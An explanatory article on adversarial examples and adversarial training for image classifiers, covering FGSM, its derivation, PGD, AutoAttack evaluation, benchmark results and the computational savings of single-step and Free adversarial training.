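# The fast gradient sign method and its extensions eFGSM and SIM in adversarial training

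## What are adversarial examples and adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to fool. During training, developers slightly alter inputs so that the network gets them wrong, then train it on those inputs with the correct labels. Each example must be attacked again every time it is used, because the network has changed since the last time, so the computation needed for training depends largely on the attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an input using a single gradient, needs the least computation of these attacks, but networks trained on it often resist few others. Two extensions, SIM and eFGSM, are meant to fix this while keeping computation low, by carrying information over from one pass through the training data to the next. Most of the experiments concern image classifiers, although *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and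 colleagues, 2024) lists uses from malware detection to speech synthesis.

### The loss and its two gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, x, and returns one score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training usually measures how wrong the classifier is on an image whose true class is y with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to y. The loss is about 0.11 when p_y is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p_y is 0.1.

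This loss depends on the weights θ inside the network and also on the pixels. Ordinary training holds the images fixed and works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Those rates of change make up the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇_θ L, and training moves the weights against it so that the loss falls. An attacker holds the weights fixed instead. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, gives ∇_x L just as easily: one number per pixel value, which together point in the direction in which the image must change for the loss to rise. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, work it out for the cross-entropy loss. With z_i for the score of class i and p_i for its probability, their result can be rearranged as

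$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

A step along this gradient lowers the score of the true class and raises the others, with most weight on the most likely wrong classes. When p_y is extremely close to 1, every term of the gradient is close to zero, and rounding can make them all exactly zero, leaving an attacker with no direction to step in.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

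Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and they produced a convincing adversarial example for every sample on every network they studied.

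Adversarial changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about five times as large made the same network misclassify only 5% of the images. Some of the altered images also fooled models other than the one they were made for, with rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

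Most later work instead fixes the permitted size of the change in advance and looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. Size is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖_∞, which is the largest absolute change to any single input value. The limit on this norm is called the perturbation budget, ε. An attacker may therefore alter every pixel, as long as none changes by more than ε.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the usual limit ε on the change to each pixel is 8/255. Digital images commonly store each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each channel up or down by eight levels, about 3% of the range. For MNIST the usual ε is 0.3, nearly ten times as large. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) observes that MNIST images are essentially binary, ink or no ink, and people can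 still read them after changes of about this size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

Researchers choose the thresholds by convention, so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the budget. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard for robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call resistance to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Shifts in position or colour can also fool a classifier, and many fall well outside an ℓ∞ budget.

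Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has to work without them, for instance by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) justifies assuming white-box access in testing on the grounds that we want to know how a model does in the worst case. In adversarial training, the assumption always holds because whoever trains the network also runs the attack.

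### Training as a min-max problem

Before FGSM, Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of them into the MNIST training set and continually replaced part of the pool. Test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size regularised only by penalising large weights. But their method of finding adversarial examples took a lot of computation. FGSM made the training practical by generating them faster. Goodfellow and colleagues kept the clean loss in training and gave it the same weight as the adversarial loss.

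The formulation in general use today drops the clean half. Bai and colleagues trace it to work by Huang and co-authors in 2015 and to a robust-optimisation treatment by Shaham and co-authors. Mądry and colleagues put it at the centre of the field:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

For one image x with label y and the current weights θ, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The expectation 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over images drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that make the average small. If the loss were low at the true inner maximum for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed on any of them, including attacks not yet invented. Training against a list of known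 attacks does not guarantee protection against new ones.

In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each small batch of images, the program freezes the weights and runs an attack, then freezes the perturbed images and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that, for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at an inner maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst perturbation may change once the weights move. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their units are not differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiment, and report that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

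The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks predicted the same class for every input, even where ordinary training made the same network accurate.

### Why the inner maximum is only an approximation

The loss is not concave in δ. It has many peaks, so an attack that climbs one can miss a higher one elsewhere in the budget. Exact methods exist for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Fixing which units are active makes the network linear and the problem easy, but n units allow up to 2^n combinations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the verification problem as NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. After an order-of-magnitude improvement, the paper's method could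 verify networks with 300 ReLU units each. Image classifiers have far more, and training would require a new solution for every image at every step.

So every practical attack returns a lower bound on the inner maximum. Evidence on how loose this bound is comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The peaks they reached were far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better peaks. Their evidence does not rule out isolated higher peaks that gradient methods miss, as they acknowledge.

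### BIM and PGD

The obvious way to climb is in small steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues starts at the clean image, x_0 = x, and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

Each step moves every pixel by the same amount α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The attack then recomputes the gradient at the new image. Clipping pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range of valid pixel values. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel that starts at 100 stays between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 252 stays between 244 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 and chose the number of steps as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8. This rule of thumb was meant to let the image reach the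 ε limit without wasting computation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, differs mainly in where it begins:

$$x_0 = x + \delta_0,\quad \delta_0 \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big)$$

Here d is the number of input values, and Π is projection, which moves a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection is the same clipping as in BIM. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to descent on the negative loss. The random start gives the attack a different starting point for the same image in each pass through the data, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch during training.

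PGD-k means PGD with k steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7, using a step size of 2 and ε = 8, both in units of 1/255. Seven steps of 2 total 14, so the attack can cross nearly the whole permitted width of 16. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Each step requires its own gradient, so PGD training takes much more computation than training with a single-step attack.

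### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, for the same reason that nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly. Papers instead report the share that the model classifies correctly under a particular attack. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower the reported figure.

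Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. A robust accuracy without a named attack and budget is therefore close to meaningless. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes reporting clean and robust accuracy side by side as standard practice.

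Robust accuracy measured with PGD depends on the tester's choice of step size and loss function, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, which needs no tuning. In tests on more than 50 published models, it gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. The first two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of score differences that does not change when all the scores are rescaled, which avoids the vanishing gradient described earlier. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box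 method, so it does not depend on the model's gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

AutoAttack's result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, though often a tight one. For a model that led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 66.58%, and the best known attack gave 66.56%. The leaderboard excludes certain designs, such as randomised classifiers, on which standard attacks are less reliable. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still names AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

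### The data sets

Most results on single-step training use five image datasets. The table gives their sizes and usual budgets. Its last two columns show the average clean accuracy and average AutoAttack accuracy of the robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard, as calculated in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Data set | Classes | Training images | Image size | Usual ε | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
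|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 0.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32, colour | 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 32 × 32, colour | 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 × 64, colour | 8/255 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | varies, colour | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

MNIST is nearly solved. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts, so success on MNIST is weak evidence of robustness on photographs. CIFAR-10 is the usual benchmark. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, where the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and both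 averages are about 21 points lower. ImageNet looks easier than CIFAR-100 in the table partly because its perturbation budget is half as large. The averages give only a rough ranking, because they mix architectures and some models had extra training data.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. It tests more than twenty low-compute training methods under common settings and without outside data. One of them, FGSM-PCO, reached 84.69% clean accuracy and 48.52% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a closely related network, it reached 59.67% and 11.24%.

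## How does FGSM build an attack from one gradient?

FGSM avoids the search for the highest peak of the loss by replacing the loss with a linear approximation, whose maximum has a simple formula. Goodfellow and colleagues published the method in 2014:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Apart from clipping, FGSM is a single BIM step with α = ε, so it moves each pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

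### From the loss to a signed step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order Taylor approximation is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker cannot change L(x), so they make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δ_i between −ε and ε. Each pixel has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term g_i δ_i reaches its maximum, ε|g_i|, when δ_i is +ε for a positive g_i and −ε for a negative one. Together, these choices give δ = ε sign(g). The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

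If g_i is exactly zero, changing that pixel's value does not affect the linear approximation. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) sets sign(0) to 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged.

Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 changes by as much as a pixel with a gradient of 10. The scale of the loss therefore doesn't affect the attack. When a classifier is very confident and its gradient is tiny, FGSM still takes a full step, as long as rounding has not turned the gradient into zeros.

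For a smooth loss, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss FGSM reaches falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε². Halving a small ε therefore cuts the bound on this shortfall to about a quarter. But the constant in the bound depends on how sharply the loss curves, and the linear approximation can be poor on real networks at the usual budgets.

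FGSM does not guarantee a misclassification. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet images altered with FGSM, for ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale.

### Clipping to the valid range

Like BIM, FGSM needs clipping to keep each value within the range that an image can hold. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, clip as follows:

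$$x_{\text{adv}} = \min\big\{1,\ \max\{0,\ x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\}\big\}$$

FGSM takes a single step of size ε from the clean image, so it needs no clipping to stay within the ε limit. Clipping to the valid pixel range cancels some of the changes. For example, a blank MNIST pixel is already at 0, so it stays there if its gradient is negative. The clipped perturbation is still optimal for the linear approximation, because each pixel ends up at the end of its permitted interval that gives the higher approximated loss.

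### The same derivation with an ℓ2 budget

The answer changes if the budget limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, its ℓ2 norm. All the pixels then share one allowance, so the attacker should spend most of it where the gradient is largest. The product g·δ equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, which is greatest when δ points the same way as g:

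$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The predicted rise in the loss is now ε‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this attack as "Fast Gradient L2".

Both steps belong to one family. For a budget on the ℓp norm with p greater than 1, Lyu and colleagues derive

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

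For p = 2, the exponent is 1, which gives the normalised gradient. As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0 and the bracket becomes 1, leaving only ε times the sign of the gradient. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole perturbation goes to the pixel with the largest gradient.

### A worked example

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, +1 and −1. It computes a score s = w·x + b from an input x, a weight vector w and a constant b, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. It assigns class +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and its loss on an example with label y is log(1 + e^(−ys)).

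With w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0, an input x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) whose true class is +1 has a score of 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3. The model therefore predicts the correct class, with a probability of 57.4%. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −0.426 times w, or about (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21), and its signs are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the input to (0.3, 0.7, 0.1). The new score is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.05 = −0.05, so the predicted label changes to −1.

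An ℓ2 step of length 0.1 changes the input by only (−0.087, +0.044, −0.022). The score falls to about 0.07, and the label survives.

| Attack | Perturbed input | Score | Probability of +1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.400, 0.600, 0.200) | 0.300 | 57.4% | 0.554 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | (0.300, 0.700, 0.100) | −0.050 | 48.8% | 0.718 |
| ℓ2 step, length 0.1 | (0.313, 0.644, 0.178) | 0.071 | 51.8% | 0.658 |
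| ℓ2 step, length 0.173 | (0.249, 0.676, 0.162) | −0.097 | 47.6% | 0.743 |

The ℓ2 step of length 0.1 looks weak because 0.1 is a much tighter limit in the ℓ2 norm than in the ℓ∞ norm. The FGSM perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √3, or about 0.173. To compare attacks across norms, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) multiplies the ℓ∞ budget by d^(1/p), where d is the number of inputs. For three inputs and p = 2, this gives the same 0.173. An ℓ2 step of this length does more damage than FGSM, but it moves the first input by 0.151, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

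For logistic regression, FGSM finds the true inner maximum even though the loss is curved. The linear approximation gives a loss of 0.703 after the attack, while the actual loss is 0.718. The loss always rises as the score of the true class falls, and that score is exactly linear in x, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. Of the eight ways to move each of the three inputs up or down by 0.1, only the one FGSM picks flips the label.

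Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

### Why small changes add up

In the example, the score fell by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. In general, a signed step changes a linear model's score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with n. A large image can therefore contain thousands of changes too small to see, all pushing the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, so most of its effect cancels.

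Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too linearly, whereas earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. People build networks from almost linear units, such as ReLUs, because they make networks easier to train. Under this linearity explanation, a perturbation that works on a linear model should also work on these networks. FGSM was a test of this idea as well as an attack. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%.

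"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that as ε varied for a single digit, the class scores changed along nearly straight segments and the wrong prediction stayed the same over a wide range of ε. This fits adversarial examples occupying large regions better than tiny isolated pockets. The linear explanation also accounts for why different models make the same mistakes, if they all resemble the same linear classifier. When a linear softmax classifier and a maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points, and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they agreed 54.3% of the time. FGSM raised the RBF network's error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%. Since this RBF network was also a much less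 capable classifier, its low confidence is suggestive at best.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that units with more inputs normally start with smaller weights, in proportion to 1/√n for n inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. With weights of that size, the damage grows in proportion to √n rather than n. For one linear unit with normally distributed weights of variance 1/n, and ε = 8/255, a signed step changes the output by about 1.4 on a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 inputs) and about 9.7 on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 inputs). Moving each input up or down by ε at random typically changes the output by about 0.03 at either size.

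Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for a broad class of ReLU networks before training, and also tested it after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained one network per size and training setting. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Training against PGD weakened this dependence on image size, and sufficiently strong PGD training removed it but also reduced accuracy somewhat. This is good evidence that the network's gradients, rather than the content of the images, cause much of the effect.

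*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) makes the linear argument precise for convolutional networks with random weights. For a two-class network that predicts from the sign of its output, the paper proves that the output is usually small, that the gradient is not small, and that the gradient barely changes over the distance a step has to cover. A single ℓ2 gradient step therefore flips the prediction with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible. The result covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU networks.

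Researchers still dispute whether linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples in trained networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time, then offered an alternative. Under another family of theories, adversarial examples result from high-dimensional geometry. If images of each class are spread smoothly over a space with many dimensions, nearly all of them must lie close to a boundary between classes, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes. Across many architectures, adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution increased. But images of the same class also became more tightly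 concentrated, which contradicts the assumption of smooth spreading. The study leaves open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the directions that encode them overlap, which is called superposition. An attacker can then change many overlapping features slightly, so that their small effects on one target feature add up. In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. For a real image classifier, they could show only that adversarial training improved an indirect measure of superposition. Their account relies on the same arithmetic as FGSM, adding many small terms with matching signs, so it and the linear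 explanation could both be true. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes vulnerability to the high dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds, roughly the sets of inputs that it confidently assigns to each class.

### Aiming at the least likely class

FGSM raises the loss of the true class without choosing which wrong class takes its place. On ImageNet, this often produces dull mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. An attacker can instead choose a target class and lower its loss. The single-step least-likely class method, or Step-LL, targets the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image:

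$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big), \qquad y_{LL} = \arg\min_k\, p_k(x)$$

The minus sign is there because the attack lowers a loss. For a well-trained classifier, the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so Kurakin and colleagues expected the attack to cause mistakes such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

With two classes, Step-LL and FGSM produce the same perturbation whenever the clean prediction is correct, because raising the score of one class is the same as lowering the score of the other. With more classes, they differ. When the network is almost certain of the true class, the gradient for FGSM nearly vanishes, but the gradient for Step-LL stays large enough to compute. It is close to ∇_x z_y − ∇_x z_LL, the difference between the score gradients of the true class and the least likely one. Step-LL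 also doesn't use the true label, which matters when a network trains on its own attacks.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, needed only slightly larger ℓ2 perturbations than untargeted ones, and that the gap narrowed as images grew. Step-LL addresses the inner maximisation only indirectly, because lowering the loss of the target class does not maximise the loss of the true class. Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless got their best ImageNet results by training on single-step attacks that targeted either the least likely class or a random one, and they used Step-LL for their main experiments.

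### The original training objective

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight, which is α = 0.5 in their objective:

$$\tilde L(\theta,x,y) = \alpha L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" did not look for a better value of α. The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Its derivative therefore doesn't show how the perturbation would change with the weights.

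For logistic regression, the adversarial half has an exact form. FGSM lowers the score of the true class by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss after the attack is

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)}\big)$$

In the worked example, the exponent is 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05, which gives the loss of 0.718 in the table. To make this loss small, training has to push the clean score well above ε‖w‖₁, either by raising the score or by shrinking the weights. This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Unlike weight decay, the adversarial penalty fades once the model classifies an example with a comfortable margin. For maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but L1 weight decay on the first layer left the training error stuck above 5% even with a coefficient of 0.0025.

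Deep networks have no such exact form, but the first-order approximation gives one that holds for small ε. With α = 0.5, the mixed objective becomes

$$\tilde L \approx L(\theta,x,y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1$$

FGSM training is approximately ordinary training with a penalty on large input gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained some CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty and others with FGSM examples, and the two groups closely matched in accuracy, gradient size and vulnerability to attack. The attacks in the study changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, far less than the usual 8/255 (about 3%), so the match supports the approximation only for small perturbations.

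### The MNIST results

Goodfellow and colleagues first found that the mixed objective improved accuracy on clean images. In a maxout network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, it reduced test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. When they increased the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, it overfitted under ordinary training and its error was 1.14%. The mixed objective lowered the larger network's error to an average of 0.782% over five runs, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of the best competing method.

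The error rate on FGSM images at ε = 0.25 fell much further, from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on its remaining mistakes. Two control experiments replaced the FGSM perturbation with random noise. Adding or subtracting ε at random for each pixel left the FGSM error at 86.2%, and uniform noise between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. The first control changed each pixel by exactly as much as FGSM does, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbation.

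These results are not a good measure of robustness today, because the 17.9% comes from the same single-step attack that produced the training examples, and a multi-step attack can succeed where that one fails. The gain on clean images also did not carry over to larger problems. When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Step-LL in 2016, they replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial ones and gave each of those a weight of 0.3. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small data set but can hurt one that underfits a large data set.

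## How much computation does a single step save?

FGSM training needs a quarter as many passes through the network as PGD-7 training for each batch of images. The time saved also depends on how many epochs (passes through the training data) each method needs and on work outside the attack.

### Counting passes

In a forward pass, the network computes its scores and the loss, and in the backward pass, backpropagation computes the gradients. Ordinary training makes one forward-backward pass per batch to get the gradient for the weights. FGSM training makes two, the first on the clean images to get the input gradient and the second on the perturbed images to update the weights. PGD-k training makes k + 1, using k passes to build the perturbation and one to update the weights.

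| Training | Attack passes | Weight passes | Total | Relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 5.5 |

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same count. It cites an ImageNet model trained against a 30-step attack. The training ran on 128 GPUs and took 31 times the computation of ordinary training.

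The count treats all passes as equal, but an attack pass can be somewhat shorter because it doesn't need the gradients for the weights, only the gradient for the input. A program can also reuse passes. The mixed objective of Goodfellow and colleagues needs a weight gradient on the clean images, and FGSM already sends those images through the network, so in principle two passes are still enough. The simplest version of *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a method that trains on clean and adversarial images together, reused passes in this way and was unstable, possibly because the network's normalisation layers used averages from the current batch during training but long-run averages during the attack.

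### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues removed the extra pass altogether. Their method, Free adversarial training, gets the input gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images. At the start of training, δ is zero.
2. Make one forward-backward pass, which gives both ∇_θ L and ∇_x L at x + δ.
3. Move the weights against ∇_θ L. Replace δ with δ + ε sign(∇_x L), clipped to between −ε and ε.
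4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch until it has had m passes.
5. Move to the next batch and keep δ as the starting perturbation.

The number of epochs is then divided by m, so the total number of weight updates matches ordinary training. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 passes through the data, with eight weight updates on each batch per pass.

Without the replays, the new perturbation would never be applied to the images it was computed for, because the next pass would use a different batch. Even with replays, δ is always one weight update out of date, and on the first pass through each batch it was computed for other images. Replaying also risks forgetting, since the network trains repeatedly on a few images and then does not train on them again for a long time. When Shafahi and colleagues tested this by adding replays to ordinary training, clean accuracy fell only slightly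 for small m but sharply for large m.

For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes, Free training with m = 8 took 785, and PGD-7 training took 5,418. Free training gave 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20, close to the 87.3% and 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-7 network. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.9%.

On ImageNet, Free training took about two days on four P100 GPUs. At ε = 4/255, training a ResNet-50 with PGD-2 took 3.5 times as long as Free training and reached 36.4% robust accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 31.9% for Free training. Free training of a ResNet-152 reached 36.0% and took about 2.4 times as long as Free training of the ResNet-50. A developer could recover most of the lost robustness by using part of the saved time to train a larger network, although that network would also take more computation to run.

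### What made FGSM training take minutes

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to two passes per batch, using FGSM from a random starting point. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes on a single RTX 2080 Ti GPU. They also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly:

- A cyclic learning rate changes the size of the weight updates during training. It rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, which lets networks reach good accuracy in tens of epochs rather than hundreds.
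- Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which recent GPUs process faster.

Wong and colleagues applied both techniques to all three kinds of adversarial training and looked for the fewest epochs needed to reach 45%. They also timed the original PGD-7 and Free code on their own GPU.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
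|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free (m = 8), original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free (m = 8), fast techniques | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, fast techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

The table counts each replay in Free training as an epoch, so its 80 epochs are ten trips through the data.

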